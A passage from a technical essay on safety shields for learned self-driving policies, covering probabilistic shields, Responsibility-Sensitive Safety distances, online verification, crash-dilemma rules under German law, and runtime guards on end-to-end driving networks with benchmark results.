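where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. A computer works this out for one step, then two, and so on up to h. The shield treats an action a as safe if its own sum, Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p_{h−1}(s′), is at most a chosen limit ε. The horizon h has to be finite in most cases, because anything with a fixed chance of happening at each step will almost certainly happen if the car drives for long enough.

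Koenighofer and colleagues tried this on a simulated delivery drone, with a 5 per cent chance at each step that wind would push it sideways. With ε = 0, the drone flew the long way round a building. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it took a shorter route between buildings and kept slightly further from the walls than a drone without a shield. Lower values of ε led to fewer crashes in training, but drones whose shields allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one with ε = 0.

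The risk of a whole trip can exceed the limit even if every action stays within it, because the shield calculates each action's risk as if the car will be as cautious as possible afterwards, and the policy may not be. Suppose ε is 1 per cent, and driving past a parked van without slowing carries a 0.8 per cent chance of hitting someone, while slowing down carries none. The shield allows full speed at each van because the car could still slow for all the later ones. A policy that never slows for 20 vans therefore has a total risk of 1 − 0.992²⁰, or about 15 per cent. Cano Córdoba gives an example in which the total risk comes arbitrarily close to certainty, however strict the limit on each action.

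One remedy is to track the risk already taken and refuse further risks once a set budget is used up. Koenighofer and colleagues note that such schemes are hard to compute and tend to be overcautious, because they restrict the car based on dangers it has already passed unharmed. Refusing every avoidable risk would keep the total risk down in the van example, but in general it can leave the car with no permitted action even when a sufficiently safe policy exists.

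Cano Córdoba compares an absolute safety threshold with one relative to the best available action. Suppose the best action in some state avoids harm with probability 0.75 and the designer sets a threshold of 0.6. An absolute threshold permits only actions that avoid harm with probability at least 0.6, while a relative one lowers that minimum to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The relative threshold therefore becomes more lenient as the best available action becomes less safe. But an absolute threshold may rule out every action, in which case the shield has to fall back on the safest one.

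The guarantee that holds for every policy is weaker for a probabilistic shield than for one built from the worst-case game. Each permitted action leaves some way to keep the risk over the next h steps within ε, but an unlucky outcome can still put the car in a state with no safe action, and a reckless policy can repeatedly take as much risk as the shield allows.

### Safe distances as a formula

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye published in 2017, replaces the search through states with algebra. For two cars in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

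d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The formula supposes that the front car suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking the model allows it. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond and, at worst, accelerates at a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The term v²/(2b) plays the same part as v(v − 1)/2 in the cell example.

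For two cars travelling at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is about 23 m. If the designer assumes that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap falls to about 14 m. The proof holds for either value, but the designer has to choose one, and the proof does not cover a car that keeps the shorter gap on an icy road, where it cannot brake at 6 m/s².

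Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also has rules for sideways distance and right of way. It aims to keep the car from causing a crash, but other road users could still hit it. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no crashes. Cai and colleagues point out that the rules do not guarantee that cars make progress. Their own protocol guarantees safety in all traffic and progress when traffic is sparse. However, it requires every car to follow the protocol and know what its neighbours intend to do, a condition that a street with a cyclist on it does not meet.

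The formula is compact enough for engineers to attach it to a finished network. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard at the command output of a trained driving network. Each of its five rules sets a single limit on throttle, brake or steering. The limits on following distance come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and those on cornering come from a simple model of how a car turns. The guard needs no retraining and has no learned parts, but it works only with networks that expose information about the scene, such as where other vehicles are.

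### Checking each plan during the drive

Online verification handles scenes that a formula for two cars in a lane does not cover, such as a junction with six road users. It checks only the plan that the car is about to follow, starting from the current state. For each new plan, a program computes every place the other road users could occupy over the next few seconds if they obey the traffic rules. It then checks that the car stays clear of all those places, allowing for steering and measurement errors. It also looks for a fail-safe trajectory that takes the car from the end of the checked part of the plan to a safe stop.

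The car adopts a new plan only if both checks succeed. Otherwise it follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle, which the program has already verified. By the same induction as before, a car that starts with a verified way to stop has one at every later cycle. The program shows at each cycle that the car is still inside the winning region, without computing the whole region. It may reject some safe plans.

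*SanDRA* (2025) applies this idea to driving decisions by a large language model. If the program cannot verify any of the model's proposed actions, the car brakes to a standstill along a fail-safe trajectory. In one scenario, the car approached a junction with traffic lights, and once the researchers added formal traffic rules to the check, the program found no safe action and the car stopped. Each extra rule makes more states unsafe, so the car has fewer safe actions and relies on its fail-safe more often.

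Kochdumper and colleagues tested a related shield on 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of motion-planning problems. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning without the shield, then ran it with and without the shield. The shield computes the positions the car could reach under all available commands and removes the commands that could lead to a collision. If the policy chose a removed command, the shield substitutes the closest remaining one.

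| | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 10 | 0 |
| Goal reached | 1,907 | 1,925 |

The shield took 0.043 seconds on average to find a command, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 60 cm. With the shield, the car also reached its goal in 18 more scenarios. At most ten of these could have ended in a collision without the shield, so the others must have failed in some other way.

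The absence of collisions is partly an experimental finding, because the proof covers only the short time that the shield plans ahead. The shield planned 0.8 seconds ahead and made a new plan every 0.4 seconds. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 1.7 seconds to stop, so a plan can be free of collisions for 0.8 seconds and still end in a state where a crash is unavoidable. The one-step check in the cell example has the same flaw. Kochdumper and colleagues acknowledge that their basic guarantee covers only a finite time, and suggest adding a fail-safe planner or requiring every plan to end in a safe stop.

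The test also left out the hardest part of the task, which is finding other vehicles in camera images. The policy was not end-to-end, because it was given the car's own state, its distances to the lane edges, the road edges and the goal, and the states of nearby vehicles. The shield used the car's state and a prediction of every position that law-abiding road users could occupy, so the proof did not cover a driver who ran a red light. According to Guan and colleagues, most public work on end-to-end driving still reports better benchmark scores, and very little of it offers formal guarantees.

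The best recent result on how much time shielding loses comes from *DualShield* (2026), which protects a diffusion planner, a planner that generates a trajectory by refining random noise. In tests with other vehicles that behaved unpredictably, an unshielded diffusion planner succeeded in 90 per cent of runs. It collided in the other 10 per cent because it had predicted that a nearby vehicle would hold its speed, and the vehicle accelerated. An earlier shielded planner avoided every collision but drove more slowly and jerkily. *DualShield* was the fastest of the planners that the researchers class as safe, although it also predicted that other vehicles would hold their speed.

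It does this with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a version of the backward calculation for continuous positions and speeds that allows for everything the other vehicles might do. The shield checks the final command against the result, and the planner uses the result earlier to steer its search away from dangerous states, so the car reacts sooner than it would with a last-moment check alone. The method is hard to extend to a crowded street because, as Kochdumper and colleagues point out, it needs a grid over all possible states, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

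## Binding the car's choice where every action does harm

The shield's proof does not cover a car outside the winning region. Koenighofer and colleagues advise designers to define a fallback strategy for that case, such as a predefined action like braking or a restriction to the safest action still available. Choosing between these is hard on a street because a car outside the region may not be about to hit anyone.

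### Certain collisions and possible ones

Fraichard and Asama introduced the term "inevitable collision state" for a state from which a robot eventually hits something, whatever path it takes. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) applies the idea to public roads, arguing that nobody can guarantee an automated vehicle's safety there because other traffic passes close by at very different speeds and a fast car has little room to manoeuvre. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) gives a simple example, in which another vehicle swerves abruptly into the car's path and leaves it no way to avoid a collision.

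Whether a collision is inevitable depends on what other road users do next, which is unknown to the car. The winning region is defined by their worst possible response, so a car passing parked vans can be outside it for the whole street without being in an inevitable collision state.

Engineers can tell the two conditions apart afterwards. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) uses the recorded paths of the surrounding vehicles to calculate whether the car could have missed them all within the grip of its tyres. A company could use this to sort its crashes by whether the car could still have avoided them at a given moment, which a collision rate per mile does not show. The method assumes that other road users would have moved in the same way whatever the car did. That is reasonable for a vehicle over a very short time, but less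 so for a pedestrian who might jump back.

A shield can't use this calculation because it has no recording of the next few seconds. It has to rely on predictions, so it will sometimes apply its dilemma rule when nobody would have been hurt. These false alarms are a reason to prefer a mild rule. If a pedestrian ends up staying on the kerb, braking hard for her jolts the passengers and may cause a driver close behind to hit the car, while swerving into the cyclist to avoid her injures someone unnecessarily.

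Intervening earlier also has a drawback. In tests with small-scale F1/10 racing cars, *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* found that having a safety check look further ahead could make collisions less likely, but made the safety controller take over much more often.

### How the car's speed creates dilemmas

The car on the two-way street is doing 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, when the pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead. Suppose the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act and then slow the car at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. At speed v, the car needs this distance to stop:

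0.2v + v²/(2 × 8)

At 50 km/h that comes to 14.8 m. The car covers 2.8 m before the brakes act, so it brakes over the remaining 7.2 m and reaches the pedestrian at √(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 7.2) = 8.8 m/s, or about 32 km/h. The same calculation for other speeds gives:

| Initial speed | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6.0 m | stops in time |
| 40 km/h | 9.9 m | stops in time |
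| 45 km/h | 12.3 m | 22 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 14.8 m | 32 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 20.7 m | 47 km/h |

An impact at 32 km/h can seriously injure a pedestrian. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) cites a British study of 108 vehicle-pedestrian collisions in which about a third of the severe injuries occurred at impact speeds below 30 km/h.

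At 50 km/h the car is in a dilemma state, but in the same scene at 40 km/h it would stop without doing harm. The network set the speed earlier, when every action was still harmless. A shield that acts only in the dilemma cannot change that speed beforehand, so it cannot limit how often dilemmas arise.

Suppose pedestrians step out at distances spread evenly between 0 and 40 m, and the car never has room to swerve. The car cannot stop in time in 37 per cent of cases at 50 km/h, 25 per cent at 40 km/h and 15 per cent at 30 km/h. A policy that drives at 50 km/h could therefore face a dilemma more than twice as often as one that drives at 30 km/h, even if the same shield enforces the dilemma rule perfectly in both.

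A speed limit beside parked vehicles reduces the number of dilemmas. The shield can enforce it like any other rule, because the car can nearly always slow down before reaching them. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of planning for uncertain events, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) represent a blocked view by shrinking the set of safe states to allow for someone hidden behind the obstruction. They contrast reactive methods, which respond once the car has detected a hazard, with proactive methods, which keep a way out open while the hazard is still uncertain. A driver who gets ready to brake before a hidden crossing is planning proactively.

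No practical speed limit removes all dilemmas. The car could drive no faster than 27 km/h to stop within 5 m, and no faster than 15 km/h to stop within 2 m. The builder has to choose a stopping distance, and the number of dilemmas that remain depends on how often people step out closer than that, which can only be measured on real streets.

A builder might prefer to cap the overall probability of a dilemma and let the policy decide where to slow down. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that any shield that enforces such a cap on every policy also interferes with some policies that would have stayed within the cap anyway.

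Suppose, for example, that half of all trips use one street and half use another, and that driving fast on either carries a 1.6 per cent chance of a dilemma. The cap is an average of 1 per cent per trip. A policy that drives fast on only one street has an average risk of 0.8 per cent, which is within the cap, but a policy that drives fast on both exceeds it. When the car drives fast on one street, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the other. To enforce the cap, it must therefore restrict speed on at least one street, which overrides a policy that drives fast only there and is within the cap. A fixed speed limit on both streets interferes more, but it is much easier to check.

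### A fixed action

The simplest dilemma rule is to brake as hard as possible and stay in lane. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024) make an emergency stop the last of several fallbacks in a planner for automated cars. If no ordinary manoeuvre passes the safety check, the car can continue its last planned trajectory or follow a fail-safe one. The emergency stop skips the check so that the car always has a command to execute. Spieker and colleagues therefore want it to be simple, deterministic and independent of any knowledge of the scene. In the driving test they report, the check rejected a lane change in front of a fast vehicle, and the car stayed in its lane. Because the car still had this safe option, the test does not show how the emergency stop performs in a dilemma.

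*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar sequence, in which a robot first tries to stop, then to back up, then to find a new plan, and finally asks for a human operator. The paper's guarantee assumes that a verified safe stop is available in every state in which the robot operates. That assumption fails on the street because the car needs 14.8 m to stop and has 10 m. The later steps don't help either, because the car reaches the pedestrian in about 0.8 seconds.

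A fixed action can also be plainly wrong. Suppose the oncoming lane is empty, but a row of plastic bollards runs along the centre line. If the ordinary rule is "hit nothing", the car has no safe action, so it takes the fixed one and hits the pedestrian at 32 km/h instead of hitting the bollards.

### Ranked rules

A rulebook avoids this mistake by ranking rules by priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the method for nuTonomy's self-driving cars and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks that rule. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-priority rule less badly.

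A rulebook for the street might be:

1. Do not steer towards a person or an occupied vehicle.
2. If the car will hit a person, hit them as slowly as possible.
3. Do not damage property.
4. Stay in lane.

When there are bollards and the oncoming lane is empty, the car swerves, because hitting the pedestrian breaks rule 2 and swerving breaks only rules 3 and 4. When there is oncoming traffic on the left and the cyclist is on the right, swerving either way breaks rule 1, so the car brakes in its lane.

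The designer may also leave two rules unranked, so that neither has priority. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that two rules in a rulebook can be incomparable in this way. This is useful when people have not agreed on an order, but it can leave the shield unable to choose. If rules 1 and 2 are incomparable, and the car would hit the cyclist more slowly than the pedestrian, neither outcome ranks above the other. The car must still act, so the designer needs a tie-break.

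Strict priority also has a drawback. Under rules 2 and 3, hitting a person 1 km/h more slowly justifies any amount of property damage. A designer who finds that excessive can ignore differences below a threshold, but then has to choose the threshold.

### Estimated harm

A third approach is to estimate how badly each action would injure people. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, describe a planner that normally excludes every action that leads to a collision. If all actions do, it compares their expected harm instead. The harm to person k is

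h_k = c_k × (the size of the change in k's velocity in the collision)

The constant c_k represents vulnerability, based on the type of road user, the type of collision and the probability of serious injury. The planner calculates expected harm by multiplying the harm in each outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results.

The street example shows how much then depends on the method of comparison. Suppose the car swerves and hits either the cyclist or the oncoming car at 10 m/s. The cyclist is riding in the same direction at 5 m/s. The oncoming car has the same mass and is travelling at 13.9 m/s, and each car carries one person. Let c be 1 for the pedestrian and the cyclist and 0.3 for people in cars. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores sideways motion.

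| Action | Harm to each person | Total harm | Greatest harm to one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Pedestrian 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Swerve right | Cyclist 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Swerve left | Two car occupants, 3.6 each | 7.2 | 3.6 |

A rule that minimises total harm makes the car swerve into the cyclist, while one that minimises the greatest harm to any one person makes it swerve into oncoming traffic. Evans and colleagues discuss an approach of each kind, the first based on John Stuart Mill's greatest happiness principle and the second on John Rawls's theory of justice. They add restrictions to the Rawlsian approach, including that the car must keep following the traffic code and must not endanger people who had no part in creating the dilemma. These restrictions exclude both swerves, so the car brakes in lane.

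The cyclist's low score also shows a weakness in the estimate. Being hit from behind changes the cyclist's speed by only 5 m/s, but the cyclist may then fall under the wheels or strike a parked van. A different constant could account for this risk if there were data to set it.

Pickering and Burnham use impact speed in a similar way. In one of their simulations, a car travelling at 20 m/s has 10 m to brake at 5 m/s². It can stay on course and hit a rigid barrier or steer into two pedestrians, and either way the impact is at 17.3 m/s. Pickering and Burnham estimate injury to the people in the car from how far its front crumples, treating up to 0.59 m as low risk, and injury to the pedestrians from impact speed. The car then takes the path with the lower estimated cost.

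*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) applies ethical criteria to traffic situations in general and aims to distribute risk fairly among road users. Unlike a rule that applies only in dilemmas, this approach could affect how much room the car leaves the cyclist long before a collision becomes unavoidable.

### What German law requires

German law settles part of the dilemma rule. In 2021 the legislature added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, for vehicles that can drive without a driver in approved areas. Subsection 2 requires an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

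- It must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account, with human life as the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

The government's Ethics Commission on automated driving had proposed similar rules in 2017. It rejected distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and offsetting one victim against another. It said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but that those who create a risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people. It also wanted vehicles designed so that dilemmas do not arise, which supports the speed limit beside parked vehicles.

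Fixed braking alone is therefore probably not enough under the Act, because in the bollard case it would put property before a life. A short rulebook that ranks people above property meets the Act's requirement. The Act does not settle whether the car should hit the pedestrian or the cyclist. The Commission's principle about uninvolved people counts against steering into the cyclist, though a designer still has to decide who is involved.

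Opinions differ more about whether the car should minimise the number of people harmed. Pickering and Burnham cite a survey in which 75 per cent of participants wanted the car to take the path with the fewest deaths, whereas the Commission accepted only a general aim of reducing injuries.

The ban on personal characteristics affects how harm can be estimated. Evans and colleagues weight each person's claim to safety by what a society finds acceptable. This weight, which they call a valence, can reflect age group, gender or type of road user. A builder could not use the weights for age or gender in Germany. It is less clear whether the ban covers type of road user, because riding a bicycle is not a personal characteristic in the way that age is. Age can also enter through the injury model. Pickering and Burnham list it among the factors that affect a pedestrian's chance of survival, but keep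 it fixed in their model. Letting age vary could make the predictions more accurate, but the car would then be choosing between people partly by age.

A shield makes compliance with this ban easier to inspect. If the dilemma rule uses only positions, speeds and types of road user, the shield has no information about age. But this keeps age out of the decision only if the shield makes the final choice. If it permits two actions and the network chooses between them, the choice may depend on anything visible in the camera image, including a person's age.

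### Applying the rule during the drive

In a dilemma, a probabilistic shield with an absolute threshold may allow nothing. The relative threshold that Cano Córdoba compares with it goes back to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). With p(a) as the chance of avoiding harm after action a, the shield allows a if

p(a) ≥ λ × (the highest p of any available action)

where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose three actions have chances of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.02:

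| Test | Minimum chance required | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold of 0.95 | 0.95 | none |
| Relative threshold, λ = 0.9 | 0.27 | the first |
| Relative threshold, λ = 0.6 | 0.18 | the first two |

The best action always passes the relative test, so the shield always has something to execute.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two ideas in a shield that uses an absolute threshold when at least one action meets it, and otherwise allows every action whose chance is within a margin κ of the best. With the chances above, a margin of 0.05 allows one action and a margin of 0.15 allows two. A fixed margin becomes lenient when all the options are poor. If the best action has a chance of 0.02 and another has a chance of 0, a margin of 0.05 allows both, while a relative threshold with λ = 0.6 allows only the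 better one.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns policies learned from recorded data, uses a similar margin in practice. However, its formal definitions assume that some action always meets the threshold, so they do not cover a dilemma.

If the best chance is zero, neither method rules out any action. The relative test requires a chance of at least zero, which every action has, and every action is also within any margin of the best. In the street example, every action is certain to harm someone, so the shield would pass whatever the network proposed.

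The relative test can also go wrong before the chances reach zero, because it ignores how serious the harm would be. Suppose a swerve has a 0.30 chance of harming nobody but otherwise kills someone, while braking has a 0.20 chance and otherwise causes a bruise. With λ = 0.9, the shield allows only the swerve. The ranking by rules or estimated harm should therefore take over as soon as no action meets the ordinary threshold. The shield then takes two steps:

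1. Take a fixed list of emergency manoeuvres and remove those that the dilemma rule excludes, such as steering towards a person.
2. Execute the manoeuvre that ranks best among those left.

The list should include full braking in lane, and the rule should never exclude it, so that at least one manoeuvre always remains. The policy does not influence the list or what the rule excludes, which prevents it from choosing between people.

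The ranking also has to be fast. If it delays the brakes by another 0.1 seconds, the car hits the pedestrian at about 36 km/h instead of 32. The shield can avoid this delay by braking at once and ranking the manoeuvres while the car slows, provided every manoeuvre on the list begins with braking.

### What the shield then guarantees

This arrangement gives a structural guarantee that, whenever the shield finds no safe action, the car executes the listed manoeuvre that ranks best under the stated rule, given the shield's estimate of the state. The guarantee holds for any policy and needs no induction, because the shield only has to pick the best of a finite number of manoeuvres. It depends on the calculation finishing in time and on the brakes and steering carrying out the command.

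Even with the guarantee, the car may do more harm than necessary. A better manoeuvre may be missing from the list, or the shield may have failed to detect somebody. The harm model may also be wrong, and small errors can change the result. In the street example, lowering the constant for people in cars from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the total harm of swerving left from 7.2 to 4.8. The rule that minimises total harm then steers the car into oncoming traffic instead of into the cyclist. Pickering and Burnham write that their system ensures the car always steers onto the path with the lowest injury severity, but it ensures only the lowest severity according to their model.

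It is also hard to tell whether a harm model chose correctly. After a crash, investigators can see the injuries that happened, but not those that another manoeuvre would have caused. It is easier to check whether the car followed a fixed rule, because the brake and steering records show whether it braked hard and stayed in lane.

### The objection that dilemmas are too rare

A builder may object, with some justification, that dilemmas are so rare that the time would be better spent on avoiding ordinary crashes. On the street, driving at 40 km/h instead of 50 prevents the collision, while the best dilemma rule can only determine who gets hurt and how badly. A builder with limited time should set the speed limit first.

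But a car without a dilemma rule will still do something, which may be the network's proposal or a fallback that a programmer wrote for another purpose. If a car meets a dilemma once in a million trips, a fleet making half a million trips a week will meet one about every two weeks. The fallback will run more often than that, because the shield cannot always distinguish a certain collision from a possible one. Evans and colleagues argue that no planner will avoid every dilemma, because one unpredictable action in city traffic can set off a chain of events that the car cannot foresee.

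The rarity of dilemmas is a stronger reason to keep the rules for them simple than to have no rules. A harm model needs reliable injury estimates for each type of collision, and there is little data on rare events. Far less data is needed for a short rulebook that forbids steering towards people, puts people before property and otherwise tells the car to brake in lane. The rulebook will sometimes lead to a worse outcome than an accurate harm model would, but it is more defensible until builders can show that their harm models are accurate.

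## Giving the shield a view of the road in an end-to-end car

A shield can forbid steering towards people only if it receives the position and speed of everything near the car and can tell people from objects. In a conventional self-driving car, the perception module supplies this information. An end-to-end policy may never produce it, because its training corrects only the final path or command.

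Alshiekh and colleagues pointed out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) that a shield's proof does not depend on how the policy works. But a shield in a car needs an estimate of the current state, and if that estimate comes from the policy's own network, the shield depends on that network in practice.

### Three sources of state

Many end-to-end networks still produce object lists and maps, which help engineers with training and debugging. A shield can use these auxiliary outputs with almost no extra computation. They help if the network detects a pedestrian and still plans a path through her, but not if the layers that feed both detection and planning contain no information about her.

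A separate perception network can detect a pedestrian the policy missed. It needs extra computing power, and only tests can establish how accurate it is.

Radar measures an object's distance and its speed towards or away from the car, so it can register a solid object that no network has learned to recognise. But it also picks up echoes from objects beside the road, and distance and speed alone do not distinguish a person from a bollard. The rulebook for the two-way street depends on that distinction because it has the car hit bollards to avoid a person.

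| Source | Policy error it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary outputs | The network detects a pedestrian but plans a path through her | Anyone missing from the network's shared layers |
| Separate perception network | The policy misses a pedestrian | Anyone whom both networks find hard to detect |
| Radar | The network does not recognise a solid object | Whether the object is a person |

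### A guard on a finished network

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues combine auxiliary outputs with radar. They attach their guard to TransFuser v6, a network trained by imitation that takes camera, lidar and radar data. The guard works in three steps, which they call read, reason and restrict.

The guard first reads the network's object detections, bird's-eye-view map and planned path, along with the radar returns. The detections give an object's class but not its speed, so the guard matches them with the radar returns, which give speed but not class.

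It then applies five rules:

- Brake for a solid object on the planned path.
- Keep to the urban speed limit.
- Stop for a red light.
- Yield to a pedestrian who is in the car's path or about to enter it.
- Limit steering at speed, so that the tyres keep their grip.

The rules limit two numbers. One is u, the throttle minus the brake, which runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). The other is the steering command s. The rules for red lights and pedestrians first calculate the highest speed from which the car could stop within the available distance d, braking at a rate a:

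v_stop = √(2ad)

The limit on u is then (v_stop − v)/v_c, cut off at −1 and 1. Here v is the car's speed or, for a pedestrian, the worst-case closing speed, and v_c is a constant that converts a difference in speed into an amount of throttle or brake.

In the last step, the guard picks the permitted command (u*, s*) closest to the network's command (u, s), by minimising

½[(u* − u)² + (s* − s)²]

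Because each rule limits only one of the two numbers, the guard lowers u to the strictest limit and clips s to its permitted range. Suppose the network proposes u = 0.4 and s = 0.1, the speed rule allows u up to 0.2, and the pedestrian rule allows u up to −0.6. If s is within its range, the car executes u = −0.6 and s = 0.1.

The collision rule runs two checks, one using camera detections matched with radar and the other using radar alone. Both cover only a corridor around the planned path, so the rule does not trigger braking for cars parked at the kerb. In one test, the network accelerated the car towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard stopped it because the radar detected a solid object.

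Even the radar check depends partly on the network, because the network's planned path defines the corridor. When that path bends round an obstacle, the guard narrows the corridor to avoid blocking the manoeuvre. The guard may therefore check a badly judged swerve less strictly than a straight path.

### What the guard changed in simulation

The main test used Fail2Drive, a simulator benchmark with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair stage the same hazard, one with familiar objects and the other with unfamiliar ones. The car drove every route three times with the guard.

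| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfamiliar scenes** | | |
| Successful routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with fixed scenery | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a minimum-speed infraction | 72.3% | 92.0% |
| **Familiar scenes** | | |
| Successful routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
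| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 |

The 15 per cent gain in success reported in the abstract is relative, and amounts to 10.6 percentage points. According to the abstract, the guard also preserves the driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions. It does so in unfamiliar scenes, where the score went from 79.5 to 80.0, but not in familiar ones.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues took the success rates and driving scores without the guard from the benchmark's public leaderboard and measured those with it in their own runs. They attribute every difference to the guard, but other differences between the two set-ups may explain part of the gain, even though the network's weights were the same. The fall in pedestrian collisions, from about 19 in 300 runs without the guard to nine with it, is based on small counts and needs a confidence interval.

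The guard mainly reduces collisions and increases delay. Its throttle and brake rules can only slow the car, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The success rate does not count driving too slowly as a failure, so it could rise even as minimum-speed infractions became more common.

In the researchers' results on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of scenarios the network handles well, success fell from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent with the guard, so the share of failed routes rose about fivefold. This suggests that the guard sometimes intervenes when the policy is right, although the researchers say it stays inactive in those cases.

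Another braking check did worse. *AutoAgent0* added braking based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to a different network, SparseDriveV2, and its success rate on Fail2Drive fell from 63.8 to 55.6 per cent. This version was built for comparison with the paper's own system, and it could brake only when braking scored higher than the network's plan under the paper's scoring method. Still, the result shows that a builder cannot assume a braking check will help every network.

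### Which dilemma rules the guard could carry out

With the pedestrian 10 m ahead on the two-way street, the guard could enforce the rule "brake as hard as possible" by limiting u to −1, but its usual formula may not require full braking. Suppose v_c is 5 m/s and the designer sets a to 8 m/s², the car's maximum deceleration. Then v_stop is 12.6 m/s and the car is traveling at 13.9 m/s, so the limit on u is only −0.25, a quarter of full braking.

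The limit is mild because it depends on how far the car exceeds v_stop, and here the excess is small. If a is set more cautiously, at 4 m/s², the limit is −0.99. The collision rule also has an emergency limit at close range, which may require harder braking. A builder should still add an explicit rule that sets u to −1 whenever the shield finds no safe action.

The guard has no rule against steering towards a person. If the network swerves towards the cyclist, the guard may brake, but it doesn't change the steering as long as the tyres can hold the turn. If the steering limit allows a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the car could move 1.3 m sideways in the 0.8 seconds before it reaches the pedestrian, almost closing a 1.5 m gap to the cyclist.

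A builder could add a sixth rule that narrows the range of s on any side where a person is. On a bend, the range would still have to include the steering that keeps the car in its lane, so the rule would need the shape of the lane as well as the cyclist's position.

This guard cannot implement a ranked rulebook. When rules conflict, it applies the strictest limit and has no way to rank a person above a bollard. It also cannot plan a swerve through the bollards into an empty lane, because it only restricts the network's commands. Because it picks the permitted command closest to the network's, the network could still end up choosing between people.

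One of the researchers' examples shows that the shield can do little about a bad plan. The network planned a path into the oncoming lane, and the shield stopped the car because no permitted command allowed it to continue. The simulator recorded a timeout, but on a real street another vehicle might hit a car that stops in the oncoming lane.

With the two added rules, the guard could carry out the simplest dilemma rule, which is to brake fully and stay in lane. A ranked rulebook needs a component that can generate and compare manoeuvres.

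### When the policy and the shield make the same mistake

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues state that their corrections are safe only if perception reports the hazard correctly. A shield therefore gives less protection the more often its perception fails in the same encounters as the policy does.

Suppose the policy proposes a forbidden action in 2 per cent of encounters, and the shield's perception misses the person in 1 per cent. If the two errors are independent, both happen in 0.02 per cent of encounters (0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002), and the shield prevents 99 per cent of the policy's errors. If every miss coincides with a policy error, both happen in 1 per cent of encounters, and the shield prevents only half of the policy's errors.

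For cases in between, let q be the shield's miss rate and c the share of those misses in which the policy also errs. Both systems then fail in a proportion qc of encounters. If q is 1 per cent and c is 20 per cent, this is 0.2 per cent, ten times the figure for independent errors. A builder can't calculate c from the two error rates alone and has to measure it in tests that record both systems in the same encounters.

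Two networks can share errors even if they have no weights in common, because the same scenes are hard for both. Suppose 5 per cent of encounters happen in rain at dusk. In those, the policy errs 30 per cent of the time and the shield's perception misses the person 15 per cent of the time. In all other encounters, the rates are about 0.53 and 0.26 per cent. The overall rates are still 2 and 1 per cent. Even if the errors are independent within each kind of weather, both systems fail in

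0.05 × 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.0053 × 0.0026 ≈ 0.0023

of encounters, or 0.23 per cent. That is about eleven times the 0.02 per cent that a builder would get by multiplying the overall rates. Using a different type of sensor for the shield should help if rain and darkness affect it less.

### Two systems with separate perception

In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) added a runtime check to three end-to-end networks. The check gets its view of the road from BEVFormer, a separate network that combines images from several cameras into a top-down map. Fixed formulas then predict where everyone will be over the next three seconds. If four of the last five checks find a likely collision, a recovery planner takes over until the danger has passed.

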